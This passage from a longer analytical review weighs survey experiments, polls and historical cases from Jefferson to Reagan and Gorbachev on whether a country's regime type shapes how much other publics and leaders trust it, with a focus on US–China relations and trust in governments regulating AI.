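Naming the country would spare people from guessing its wealth or religion, but it may not change the average results. In *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, Suong, Desposato and Gartzke compared the roughly 20% of respondents who thought of a specific country with those who did not. They found no evidence that the average effects of the vignette differed between the two groups. The effects could change, however, when people thought of a country that contradicted the label, for example if they read "democracy" and pictured North Korea. Respondents chose for themselves whether to think of a real country, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

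Dafoe and colleagues describe an experiment in which respondents read about a country's past foreign policy, and some were told it was Iran. The name reduced the differences in what people assumed about the country's background, including its regime type, but did not remove them. People will infer more from a new fact about a country when they know less about it.

An experiment on a dispute between the United States and China in the East China Sea shows the same thing. Some Americans read that China had shot down an American military plane, and others read only about the dispute. Reading about the attack changed beliefs about whether China had hostile military intent, even though both groups knew the country was China. In another version, a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one, and the two either collided or narrowly missed each other. Beliefs about hostile intent were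 similar in both cases. People treated a deliberate attack, but not an accidental collision, as evidence of what China wanted.

Most Americans already know that China is not a democracy, so the likelihood ratio for that statement is 1, and any influence the regime has on their judgment is already part of their prior. A reminder might still change their answers by bringing the subject to mind. But we can't treat the 5 to 13 points from the experiments with unnamed countries as the share of American distrust that China's regime causes. Americans also know that China is not an ally, trades heavily with the United States and has had nuclear weapons for decades, so any part of the label's effect that came from guessing such things about an unnamed country would not apply.

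If race changes how much credit a country gets for being democratic, the most relevant figures for American views of China are the ones for non-white countries, −0.19 and −0.31. They are still a poor match because the country in those vignettes was mainly Christian and did not yet have a nuclear weapon.

Researchers could instead ask Americans to imagine that China had become a democracy. Respondents would then have to decide what else had changed, such as its policy toward Taiwan or its relations with Washington. Some of those changes might follow from democratisation and so belong in the estimate of its effect, but others would be guesses like the ones about oil and religion. No existing country resembles a democratic China, so respondents would have no real case to help them tell the two apart.

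## How the Chinese and American publics judge each other

Most of the experiments so far surveyed people in democracies. If their wariness of autocracies comes from democratic values, people in an autocracy should not share it. Researchers have tested this in China by asking whether Chinese citizens are also less willing to attack a democracy than an autocracy.

### Chinese reactions to an unnamed democracy

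In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), the political scientists Mark Bell and Kai Quek gave a large Chinese sample almost the same vignette that Tomz and Weeks had used. Bell and Quek randomly varied whether the unnamed country was a democracy, whether it was a Chinese ally, and whether it was a major trading partner.

Support for Chinese participation in an attack on the country's nuclear sites was 38.8% among respondents when the country was not a democracy and 32.9% when it was. This 5.9-point gap is about half the one Tomz and Weeks found in the United States, but close to those Johns and Davies found in the United States and Britain. An alliance with China lowered support by about as much as democracy did, while trade made almost no difference.

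Chinese respondents may not mean the same thing by "democracy" as Westerners do, so Bell and Quek looked separately at people with more exposure to the outside world, who are more likely to know the Western meaning. The gap was 5.8 points among those who spoke a foreign language and only 1.2 points among those who had been abroad in the past year. The effect would therefore probably not have been larger if all respondents had had the Western meaning in mind, although foreign travel is a rough guide to what someone means by a word.

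The result is a problem for the theory that public opinion explains the democratic peace. If citizens of an autocracy are also reluctant to attack democracies, that reluctance cannot by itself explain why democracies in particular avoid fighting each other. It could still contribute to that peace if elected leaders have to follow public opinion and autocrats can ignore it.

Experiments in Brazil and China led Suong, Desposato and Gartzke to a different conclusion. In 2013 they asked 4,214 Brazilians and 5,744 Chinese whether "Country A" should attack "Country B", a neighbour building nuclear weapons. They varied whether Country B was a democracy and whether the United Nations had authorised the attack. Among Brazilians, support was 7.7 points lower when the target was a democracy. Among the Chinese, it was only about 2.8 points lower (50% rather than 53%). A second Chinese survey, of 2,500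 people in 2015, found the same 2.8-point gap, which was not statistically significant. UN authorisation mattered more than regime type in both countries, raising Chinese support by 8 points in the first survey and 12 in the second.

Suong and colleagues concluded that Chinese respondents do not distinguish between regime types, while Bell and Quek concluded that they show the same reluctance as Westerners. The two studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. Bell and Quek found a fall of 5.9 points. This is just outside the 95% range from the larger Chinese survey by Suong and colleagues, which runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 0.1, and within the range from the 2015 survey.

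Differences in design may explain some of the remaining gap. Bell and Quek's vignette described an attack by China itself and did not mention the UN. In the 2015 survey, regime type made no difference when the UN had authorised the attack, but made a difference of about 5 points when it had not. This may be chance, or respondents may have taken UN approval as proof that the target was dangerous. Age may also matter. The average respondent in the 2013 Chinese survey was 31, and Bell and Quek found a gap of only 4.5 points among people aged 25 to 45, compared with 12.3 among those over 45.

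The difference between Brazil and China is about 5 points, slightly more than the margin of error of roughly 4.4 points. But we can't attribute it to China's form of government, because democracies also differ from one another. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues found a clear effect in Brazil and almost none in India.

### An experiment without the word "democracy"

Bakker (2020), in *The microfoundations of normative democratic peace theory*, found no effect of regime type. In the study, 226 American, 242 Russian and 277 Chinese students imagined advising the government of "My Country" in a dispute with "Other Country" over uranium fields that both had some right to. Bakker described how Other Country was governed without calling it a democracy or an autocracy, because those words may sound good or bad in themselves. Participants still noticed the difference, rating the democratic version 4.48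 and the autocratic version 1.97 on a seven-point scale of how democratic the country was.

Yet participants in all three countries were no more willing to attack the autocracy. American students were the most willing to attack overall, averaging 3.69 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.70 for the Chinese and 2.67 for the Russians. Participants were more willing to attack an opponent that had used hard power, such as its military, than one that had relied on diplomacy.

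One explanation is that people in other experiments reacted to the word "democracy" more than to the institutions it refers to. Another is that Bakker's sample was too small. With 745 participants, the margin of error on the regime effect is about a quarter of a point, or a seventh of a standard deviation. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues found an average effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation in seven democracies. Bakker's study could easily have missed an effect of that size, especially among the 277 Chinese students.

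In *Do liberal norms matter?*, Bakker describes an earlier experiment in China and the Netherlands that found an effect of regime type only among the Dutch participants. The effect disappeared when Bakker controlled for hawkishness and perceived threat, but regime type may still have mattered. If people attack autocracies because they find them threatening, controlling for threat removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

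In the 2020 study, hawkishness was the best predictor of willingness to attack, accounting for about 13% of the variation. Bakker measured it with six statements, one of which was that states are generally untrustworthy and will expand if they can. The hawkishness scale therefore partly measures distrust of states in general, whatever their regime. But answers to the six statements did not correlate well with each other, so the scale may not measure any single attitude.

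Bakker also asked about "liberal norms" such as tolerance, trust in strangers and freedom of choice. American students averaged 5.14 out of 7 and Chinese students 5.00. Students' scores did not predict their willingness to attack, which counts against the idea that growing up in a democracy gives people norms that make them gentler toward other democracies.

Together, the Chinese experiments suggest that respondents are slightly less willing to attack democracies than non-democracies, probably by 3 to 6 points. Reluctance to attack democracies is therefore not limited to people who live in one.

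### Chinese views of the actual United States

Most of the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat, even though it is a democracy. *Threat and Opportunity*, a Carter Center survey project run with Emory University, found that 61% of Chinese respondents in July and August 2025 agreed that the United States threatened China's national security. That share rose to 73% in a second survey, conducted from late October 2025 to January 1, 2026. Between the two surveys, the average rating of the United States on a feeling thermometer fell from 37 to 34.

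A 12-point rise is too large to be chance with 1,428 people in the first survey and 2,506 in the second. But the first survey was a pilot to refine the wording of the questions, so some of the rise could come from changes to the questionnaire.

The Carter Center also asked respondents who saw the United States as a threat what the threat was. The most common answers were Taiwan (83%) and international trade and economics (80%). Only 31% of them, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, named American political values such as democracy and human rights. But a question about American values does not measure whether people trust a government more or less because voters elect it.

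The same public saw room for cooperation. Three-quarters said the two countries had common interests in trade, and 68% said the same of technological innovation. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports another poll, from spring 2025. Only 17% of Chinese people considered the United States a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

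These answers are compatible with the experiments on unnamed countries. A label that changes support for a strike by a few points can have little influence once people know that the country sells weapons to Taiwan. Chinese respondents may also not see the United States as much of a democracy, since state media often describe its political system as dysfunctional.

Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested whether such coverage changes Chinese views. In March 2022 they surveyed 2,046 Chinese adults online. Half first read a text adapted from the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* about the growing hostility between Republicans and Democrats, including the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. American policymakers often warn that such divisions embolden rivals, but the divisions could also make rivals more cautious, because American leaders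 might look for a foreign scapegoat.

The text did not change how assertive respondents wanted China to be, or how strong or assertive toward China they expected the United States to become. They had evidently taken it in, because it made them less likely to say that the two American parties agree. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects on expected American assertiveness.

Respondents may already have known about American polarization, so a short text about it could have added little. Myrick and Wang reply that people who already believed America was crippled would expect it to become much weaker, whereas the average respondent expected only a slight decline. This only partly answers the objection, because people could have known about the polarization for years and decided that it did not matter. Either way, the experiment did not test regime type itself, because respondents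 read about a divided democracy, not one that had stopped being democratic. It also took place three years before American democracy scores fell sharply in 2025.

### How far to believe polls in China

Chinese respondents cannot be sure who will see their answers, and some may give the answer that seems safest. Suong and colleagues write that Chinese rules prohibit direct survey questions about national security policy, which is one reason they asked about "Country A" instead of China. Myrick and Wang did not mention their American universities before the survey, because people might answer less honestly if they knew researchers in the United States were running it.

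Myrick and Wang note that people who answer online surveys in China also tend to be richer, better educated, more urban and more politically engaged than the population as a whole. Suong and colleagues found that Chinese people with daily internet access were more likely to call democracy "absolutely important" than those without it (36% versus 26%). Online surveys may therefore exaggerate how much the word "democracy" matters in China.

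These problems affect some results more than others. In an experiment, both groups feel the same pressure to give a safe answer, so the comparison between them is still fair, although the pressure may shrink the gap. A poll has no second group to compare against, and agreeing that the United States is a threat is a safe answer in China, so the 73% may be too high. The rise from 61% is harder to explain this way, unless the pressure increased during 2025. Answers about trust in the Chinese government are the most doubtful.

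### American views of China

American opinion moved the other way in 2025. The table shows results from *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026), which draws on Pew Research Center surveys.

| Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a favourable opinion of China | 14% | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| have an unfavourable opinion of China | 83% | 81% | 77% | 71% |
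| call China an enemy | 38% | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| have confidence in Xi Jinping on world affairs | 8% | 9% | 13% | 17% |

The share of Americans with a "very unfavorable" opinion of China also fell by 10 points in a year, to 33%, according to Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025). But most Americans still dislike China, and 60% now call it a competitor.

Democrats account for most of the recent change. The share of Democrats who call China an enemy fell from 28% in 2024 to 14% in January 2026, while 44% of Republicans still do. Older Americans are also more likely to call China an enemy, at 38% of those aged 50 and over compared with 20% of younger adults.

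Support for cooperation has grown as well. A July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, found that most Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China. *US public sees China in more positive light* (Zhou, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, reports that 53% favoured cooperation and 44% favoured limiting China's growth. A year earlier, 40% had favoured cooperation, according to *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025). Threat perception has fallen furthest among the young. The Chicago Council's *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* reports that 34% of the youngest adults saw China's rise as a critical threat in 2025, down from 50% in 2020.

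Americans may have become more willing to cooperate with China without coming to trust its intentions. In May 2026, almost 8 in 10 said China wants to be the dominant world leader, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026). Someone who believes this could still favour cooperation because tariffs are expensive. In the model, that person's trust threshold has fallen, but their estimate of China's trustworthiness has not changed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* also suggests this. Two-thirds of Americans thought the tariffs had hurt their own economy, and 56% considered China's economic power the greater threat.

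Regime type cannot explain much of the change in American opinion of China, because China has remained a one-party state throughout. In Pew's telephone surveys, 52% of Americans viewed China favourably in 2011, and 22% did in the summer of 2020. Xi concentrated power during those years, and some Americans may have reacted to that. But China did not become more democratic between 2023 and 2026, when its favourable rating nearly doubled. Regime type could still permanently lower American opinion of China, while events move it up and down.

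### Whom people trust to govern AI

This mutual suspicion extends to AI. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) used parallel surveys in the United States and China to ask people whom they trusted to govern AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival's government least, with the European Union (EU), technology companies and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted many of these actors more, including the rival's government.

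Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries, though not in China. A median of 53% had "a lot" or "some" trust in the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The table shows ten of the countries.

| Respondents' country | Trust the EU | Trust the United States | Trust China |
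|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Canada | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| France | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Italy | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| Japan | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| India | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Israel | 54% | 70% | 22% |
| Indonesia | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Kenya | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 72% | 79% | 79% |

About as many Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI as trusted the United States, and more than three times as many as trusted China. Trust in the United States also differed by party. Only 36% of Democrats trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Republicans, so trust in a government's handling of AI depends partly on who is running it.

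The word "effectively" also makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone who thinks the Chinese government means well but cannot control its companies would say no to Pew's question. Someone who thinks it could control them tightly and would use AI against other countries might say yes, although only this second person fears China's intentions.

### Distrust of a regime or distrust of a rival?

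Americans could distrust China on AI because it is an autocracy or because it is their main rival. A simple model separates these two reasons. Let A be 1 if the foreign government is an autocracy and 0 if it is a democracy, and let R be 1 if it is a rival and 0 if it is not:

trust = b − rA − vR

Here *b* is trust in a democracy that is not a rival, *r* is the penalty for being an autocracy, and *v* is the penalty for being a rival. An American's trust in the EU is *b*, and their trust in China is *b* − *r* − *v*. In Pew's survey the gap is 43 − 13 = 30 points, so *r* + *v* = 30. A regime penalty of 25 and a rivalry penalty of 5 would fit, and so would the reverse. A poll that asks Americans only about China and friendly democracies can't be used to separate the two penalties.

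Chinese respondents provide a better test, because the United States and the EU are both democracies but only the United States is China's main rival. If only regime type mattered, Chinese people should trust both about equally. Li found that they trust the United States less, so *v* must be greater than zero. Some of the EU's advantage may come from its reputation for regulating technology, which is not in the model. Li's finding is also only about how people ranked governments, so we can't use it to estimate the size of *v*.

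Countries that are not rivals of either power help estimate *r*. People in Kenya and Nigeria trusted China and the United States almost equally, whereas they should have trusted China much less if people everywhere distrusted autocracies. Indonesians trusted China more than the United States. Even in France, a democracy, trust in the United States was only 4 points higher than trust in China and 26 points lower than trust in the EU.

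Rivalry does not explain everything either. Israelis trusted the United States 48 points more than China, a larger gap than in Japan or India, although Israel has no comparable dispute with China. Israel does, however, depend heavily on American support. Poushter and colleagues found that in every country, people who viewed China favourably were more likely to trust it on AI. Many respondents may have applied their general feelings about a country to a technical question they knew little about.

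Other evidence comes from rivalries between democracies. Kim, Kim and Kwak, in *Public Opinion, Rivalry, and the Democratic Peace*, found that South Koreans were reluctant to use force against non-rival democracies but less reluctant to use it against rival ones. Uji, Lim and Song study Japan and South Korea, two democracies in a long rivalry, and describe distrust between citizens as a defining feature of such relationships. Being a democracy may therefore earn a country less trust from a rival's public than from other publics.

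Rivalry explains the Chinese data better than regime type does. For Americans, both probably matter. The vignette experiments held alliances and trade constant and still found that labeling a country a democracy had a modest effect, but nobody has measured how much of Americans' distrust of China on AI comes from its form of government.

A better survey would ask each public about all four combinations of regime and rivalry. Americans could rate the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy that invests heavily in AI and has close ties to Washington. Chinese respondents could rate Russia, a friendly autocracy, and two democracies: Japan, which has territorial disputes with China, and Brazil, which does not. To measure the prior itself, researchers could also describe an unnamed AI power, randomly vary its regime and its relations with the respondent's country, and ask how likely it is to keep an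 agreement on AI.

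## How leaders have used regime type to judge rivals

Presidents and ministers know much more about a rival than survey respondents do, because they read intelligence reports, meet foreign leaders and follow a dispute for months. A crude label like "democracy" might therefore add little to what they know. Leaders also have reasons to misuse the label. One who wants a war over territory can win support by calling the enemy a tyranny, and one who needs an unsavoury ally can play down how that ally governs. Americans began calling Stalin "Uncle Joe" when they needed the Soviet Union's help against Germany.

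A speech that blames a rival's regime is poor evidence that the regime caused the distrust, because leaders often use speeches to win public support. Private letters and memos are better evidence, though officials also argue for their favourite policies in private. If regime type shaped a leader's opinion, that opinion should change soon after the rival's institutions do, rather than whenever a dispute begins. The most convincing case would be a leader who came to trust a rival after it reformed at home, but before its strength or foreign policy changed. Such cases are rare because reforming governments usually change their foreign policy at the same time.

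### Monarchies and republics

Owen (1994), in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace*, studied twelve crises between the 1790s and 1917 that took the United States into war or close to it. Owen argues that liberals believe people everywhere want safety and prosperity, so they expect governments that answer to their people to want peace. They trust states they consider liberal democracies and are suspicious of the rest. Risse similarly argues in *Democratic Peace* that democracies infer from how another state governs itself whether its motives are aggressive or defensive.

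Owen predicts that liberals will keep the same opinion of a foreign state throughout a crisis unless that state changes its institutions. He accepts that if they relabelled the state whenever a dispute arose, the prediction would be wrong and the label would be determined by power politics.

The Republicans of Thomas Jefferson's day continued to consider France a sister republic, and they stood by it in 1798 even after French officials had tried to extort money from American envoys. President John Adams drafted a message asking Congress for war but never sent it, because he did not have the votes. The Republicans' loyalty also shows that perceptions of a regime can differ from the facts. French radicals had twice expelled their opponents from government in the previous year, and by Owen's definition France was not a liberal democracy.

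The Republicans' distrust of Britain was just as durable. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France both seized American cargoes, but in 1812 the United States declared war only on Britain. In a private letter of 1810, Jefferson wrote that the nature of its government made Britain unfit "for the observation of moral duties" and that it would betray any agreement. He came close to stating outright that he had a low prior on Britain's trustworthiness because of its regime type. The Republicans had hated the British monarchy since before the American Revolution, so they did not invent this opinion to suit the dispute.

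Owen also quotes the letter as evidence that Jefferson trusted Napoleon, but the passage reads like a joke. Jefferson wrote that a "republican Emperor" would surely grant America the favour of being eaten last, as the Cyclops promised Odysseus. Britain had also given the Republicans a grievance by forcing American sailors into its navy, which France had not done.

The United States had two crises with Spain over Cuba, each under a different Spanish regime. In 1873, Spanish authorities captured the *Virginius*, a ship supplying Cuban rebels, and executed dozens of those aboard. Many Americans, including Secretary of State Hamilton Fish, argued for peace because Spain was then a republic. By 1898 Spain was a monarchy again, almost no Americans considered it a democracy, and the two countries went to war. But the United States had built a modern navy in the meantime, so the balance of power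 had changed as well as Spain's regime.

During the American Civil War, many Britons were at first cool toward the Union because Abraham Lincoln said he was fighting to restore the country, not to end slavery. In September 1862, Lincoln announced that slaves in the rebel states would be free from January, and within weeks British opinion moved toward the Union. The British cabinet was then considering a French plan for mediation, which would probably have led to armed intervention. In October the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote privately that slavery had become England's "great difficulty" in proposing peace terms, and Britain did not intervene.

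The letter is private and the timing fits, but it suggests that Palmerston feared offending the British public, not that he had come to trust the Union. The war had also just turned against the South, and the secretary for war was warning that Britain would have trouble forcing the Union to accept terms. Lincoln had changed a policy on slavery, but Americans still chose their government in the same way.

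Owen's best evidence on timing comes from the crisis of 1895–96, when President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept American arbitration of a border dispute with Venezuela. Britain had greatly expanded the right to vote in 1884, and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie soon declared, "Henceforth England is democratic," and predicted that it would be peaceful. Joseph Pulitzer, publisher of the *New York World*, praised English liberty just before the crisis and campaigned for peace during it, though two years later he campaigned for war with Spain. In January 1896, pro-American members of the British cabinet outvoted the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, and accepted the American commission on the border.

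Carnegie and Pulitzer did not make policy, however, and British democracy did not impress Cleveland. Britain also had a strategic reason to settle, because it faced growing threats from Germany and Russia. Owen replies that these threats do not explain why Britain conciliated the United States and not Germany, since both threatened British interests somewhere. Regime type could explain the difference, but so could race. Owen acknowledges that Anglo-Saxon chauvinism was strong on both sides of the Atlantic, so it is hard to separate the effects of regime type and race in the historical record, as it is in the survey experiments that Rathbun and colleagues and Tomz and Weeks dispute.

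Owen derived his theory from these cases, so he accepts that they can illustrate it but not test it. The cases do show that some people held opinions about foreign regimes long before a crisis gave them a motive to.

### Imperial Germany and the changing label

Ido Oren argued that such opinions are unstable in a 1995 article, *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace*. According to *Shifting perceptions of democracy*, a post on a Columbia University research blog, Oren studied how two leading political scientists judged Imperial Germany: John Burgess, who founded Columbia's graduate school of political science, and Woodrow Wilson, the future president. Both admired much about the German state in the late nineteenth century. Wilson changed his view as the United States and Germany became rivals, although Germany's constitution had stayed largely the same. Oren concludes that Americans define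 democracy in whatever way makes them resemble their friends and differ from their enemies.

Burgess, though, went on admiring Germany through the First World War. He lived through the same rivalry as Wilson, so rivalry alone can't have determined the label. It is also unclear whether either man ever thought Germany democratic in the usual sense. Oren (2013), in *Our Enemies and US*, reports that Wilson admired Prussia's efficient bureaucracy and that Burgess believed the Teutonic race was politically superior to all others. Oren finds a similar pattern in how American political scientists portrayed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and Stalin's Soviet Union. Their portrayals were more accommodating before the conflict with each country and more nationalist afterwards.

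Owen argues that most British and American people considered Germany undemocratic even before 1914. The chancellor answered to the emperor, not the legislature, and an American magazine called the country "mediaeval" in 1912. But American and German warships had already faced each other over Samoa in 1889 and Venezuela in 1902, so an article from 1912 doesn't show what Americans thought before the rivalry began. Magazines from the 1870s would be better evidence.

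James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin from 1913 to 1917, seems to have reacted to what Germany did. *James W. Gerard His Image of Imperial Germany 1913 1918* (American Diplomacy, 2003) attributes the unflattering view of Germany in his despatches and personal writings to suspicions about German expansion and military tactics.

A country's conduct can also keep others from recognizing its reforms. Germany adopted a liberal constitution after the First World War, but in 1923 the French still did not regard it as a fellow liberal democracy. As Owen describes it, the French saw the Germans as a people who had recently fought them and were now failing to pay reparations.

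Oren's criticism applies to modern datasets too. Many of them give the United States an almost perfect democracy score for years when it allowed slavery or denied women the vote, though few European liberals in the 1850s would have given it that score.

### Roosevelt after Munich

Franklin Roosevelt's judgment of Nazi Germany changed while the regime stayed the same. Hitler had been a dictator since 1933, yet Roosevelt experimented with conciliation between 1936 and 1938, according to a review of Barbara Farnham's 1997 book *Roosevelt and the Munich Crisis*. After Britain and France agreed at Munich in September 1938 to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, Roosevelt shifted to helping the two democracies rearm.

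Farnham (2003) argues in *The Theory of Democratic Peace and Threat Perception* that Hitler's contempt for democratic methods of accommodation alarmed Roosevelt, who took it as a sign that Hitler's aims had no limit. Roosevelt did not link the threat to Germany's type of regime, which Farnham sees as evidence against the idea that democracies always presume non-democracies to be enemies.

Roosevelt was weighing how much more likely Hitler's conduct was if he wanted a continent than if he wanted one province. A government that wants only a province has more reason to bargain for it and keep the bargain. Regime type may still have influenced Roosevelt indirectly, since he was judging Hitler by standards of compromise that democracies teach. But those standards did not lead every democratic leader to the same conclusion. In September 1938, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote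 privately to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who could be relied on to keep his word.

Germany was also growing more powerful. It had annexed Austria in March 1938 and was building up its air force. Farnham nevertheless argues that Roosevelt judged the threat mainly by Hitler's intentions.

### Nixon, Kissinger and India

The 1971 crisis in South Asia is evidence against the idea that democracies naturally trust each other. Pakistan's military government refused to accept the result of a national election won by a party from East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), and in March its army began killing civilians there. About ten million refugees fled to India. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, sided with Pakistan over democratic India, partly because Pakistan was carrying their secret messages to China. When India and Pakistan went to war in December, Nixon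 sent a naval force led by the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* toward the Bay of Bengal.

In conversations that Nixon secretly recorded, he and Henry Kissinger insulted Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, and treated India as an aggressor backed by the Soviet Union, with which it had signed a treaty in August 1971. They seem not to have trusted India any more for holding elections. In the same months they were courting Mao's China, a far more repressive state, because they wanted its help against Moscow.

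Wesley Widmaier's 2005 article on the 1971 South Asian crisis, *The Democratic Peace Is What States Make of It*, argues that shared democracy has no fixed effect, because leaders have to interpret what it means. Nixon and Kissinger thought mainly in terms of the balance of power. Jarrod Hayes argued in 2012 that India's democracy still restrained them, because they could not easily persuade Americans to share their view of a fellow democracy as a threat. On December 7, Kissinger told reporters that the administration was not anti-Indian and described India as a free country with a democratic government.

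Widmaier and Hayes could both be right, since Widmaier is mainly explaining what Nixon and Kissinger believed and Hayes what they could say. The case would then resemble 1798 and 1896, when Adams and Salisbury were ready for a war that others in their governments would not support. It is harder to show that the restraint changed anything, because the war lasted only 13 days and Nixon may never have intended to fight India. He may have sent the ships to deter an attack on West Pakistan and to show China that the United States stood by its friends.

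Rosato (2003) argues in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* that democracies do not trust or respect one another when their interests clash. The 1971 crisis and covert American action against elected governments in Guatemala and Chile fit this claim well. The events of 1896 fit it less well, since some British ministers continued to trust the United States while it was threatening British interests. Perhaps a clash of interests is enough to destroy trust only when leaders put little weight on regime type.

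### What Gorbachev changed, and for whom

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. Over the next five years he made major concessions abroad and loosened controls at home, and American officials left a detailed record of when they began to believe him. Because the foreign and domestic changes happened over the same period, researchers have difficulty separating their effects on American trust.

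| Date | Soviet act | Where |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | Accepts foreign inspection of military exercises in Europe | Abroad |
| December 1986 | Frees the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile | At home |
| December 1987 | Signs the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Abroad |
| May 1988 | Begins to withdraw troops from Afghanistan | Abroad |
| June–July 1988 | Communist Party conference approves contested elections | At home |
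| December 1988 | Announces a cut of 500,000 troops | Abroad |
| March 1989 | Holds contested national elections | At home |
| Autumn 1989 | Allows communist governments in Eastern Europe to fall | Abroad |

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Earlier arms treaties had relied mostly on satellites to catch cheating, but this one let each country inspect the other's bases at short notice and station inspectors outside a missile factory for up to 13 years. A government that planned to cheat would have been reluctant to accept these inspections, so accepting them was a credible signal that it intended to comply.

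Inspections also made trust less necessary. If the United States could detect cheating early, it had less to lose from signing a treaty with an untrustworthy state. Ronald Reagan, who liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", could therefore have signed without trusting Gorbachev.

Some American experts did not find the treaty reassuring. Brent Scowcroft, who later became George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, had criticised it because it removed missiles that helped NATO offset the larger Soviet armies. If he was right, even a hostile Soviet Union might have been happy to sign, so its signature was weaker evidence of good intentions.

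Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations on December 7, 1988, dealt with this objection more directly. He promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops within two years without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units equipped for assault river crossings. An army invading Western Europe would need such units, so a government planning an invasion would not want to give them up. But the cut covered only about a tenth of Soviet forces, and it was still only a promise when he spoke.

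Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union while it was still a one-party state. In 1983 he had called it an "evil empire". When a reporter in Moscow asked on May 31, 1988, whether he still thought so, he said no, and that he had been talking about "another time, another era". By then the two countries had signed the INF Treaty and Soviet troops had begun leaving Afghanistan. Newspapers were freer and the dissident Andrei Sakharov was back in Moscow, but the country had not yet held a contested national election.

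In January 1989, the Bush administration had more evidence about Gorbachev than Reagan had had in Moscow, but it was more suspicious of him. It paused to review policy toward the Soviet Union. Two days after the inauguration, Scowcroft said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. In April, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, predicted that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile would replace him. That prediction would be a reason for caution even if Gorbachev was sincere, because when so much depends on one leader, a rival has to consider how long that leader will last.

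The administration's view of the Soviet Union softened during 1989 and 1990, as Moscow gave up control of its allies in Eastern Europe and then accepted a united Germany in NATO. Scowcroft later treated that last concession as the end of the Cold War.

Mark Haas explains threat perception by ideological distance, the gap between the political beliefs of two countries' leaders. His 2007 article *The United States and the End of the Cold War* compares American opinions with changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. Haas argues that American leaders came to see the Soviet Union as less dangerous mainly because they believed it was liberalising. Reagan offered some support for this view in Berlin in June 1987, when he said that the differences between East and West were "not about weapons but about liberty". That was a public speech, but he also pressed Gorbachev on human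 rights in private at their summits.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* puts more emphasis on who is judging the rival. Yarhi-Milo used declassified records to study British judgments of Nazi Germany and American judgments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and Reagan. Leaders focused on vivid information, especially their own meetings with the rival's leader, and on evidence that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence agencies focused on military capabilities, which they had the staff and training to measure. Reagan and George Shultz, the secretary of state, came to trust Gorbachev partly through repeated meetings with him. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, had much of the same intelligence but remained convinced that Soviet aims were hostile.

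Haas argues that a rival's reforms themselves change opinions, whereas on Yarhi-Milo's account they should mostly persuade people who already believe that a government's domestic politics shape its foreign policy. Reagan's case fits both accounts. But the day after his "another era" remark, he gave much of the credit to Gorbachev, whom he had found different from earlier Soviet leaders. This sounds more like trust in a person than in institutions.

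The order of events also makes it unlikely that domestic reform was enough on its own. Reagan softened before the contested elections, and Scowcroft was still not convinced after them. Both men seem to have needed to see Soviet action abroad, though Scowcroft needed bigger steps. Reagan had also spent many hours talking to Gorbachev, and Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to give too much weight to that kind of evidence. His hawkish record made his own gestures to Moscow harder to dismiss as weakness.

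Russia after the Soviet collapse comes closer to the ideal case of reform without a loss of power. In February 1992, Secretary of State James Baker said that shared democratic values could now support a "democratic peace" with Russia. As Owen points out, the vast Soviet nuclear arsenal still existed, so Baker's hopes had risen while Russia could still destroy the United States. But Moscow was otherwise weaker, having lost its allies, much of its army and a great deal of territory.

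### Power, and who is in charge

Realists offer a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union became less threatening because it became weaker. Its economy was stagnating, and Gorbachev had good reason to retreat from an arms race he could not afford. This weakness helps explain why he made concessions, but it does less to explain why Reagan, Weinberger and Scowcroft reached different conclusions about the same declining country's aims.

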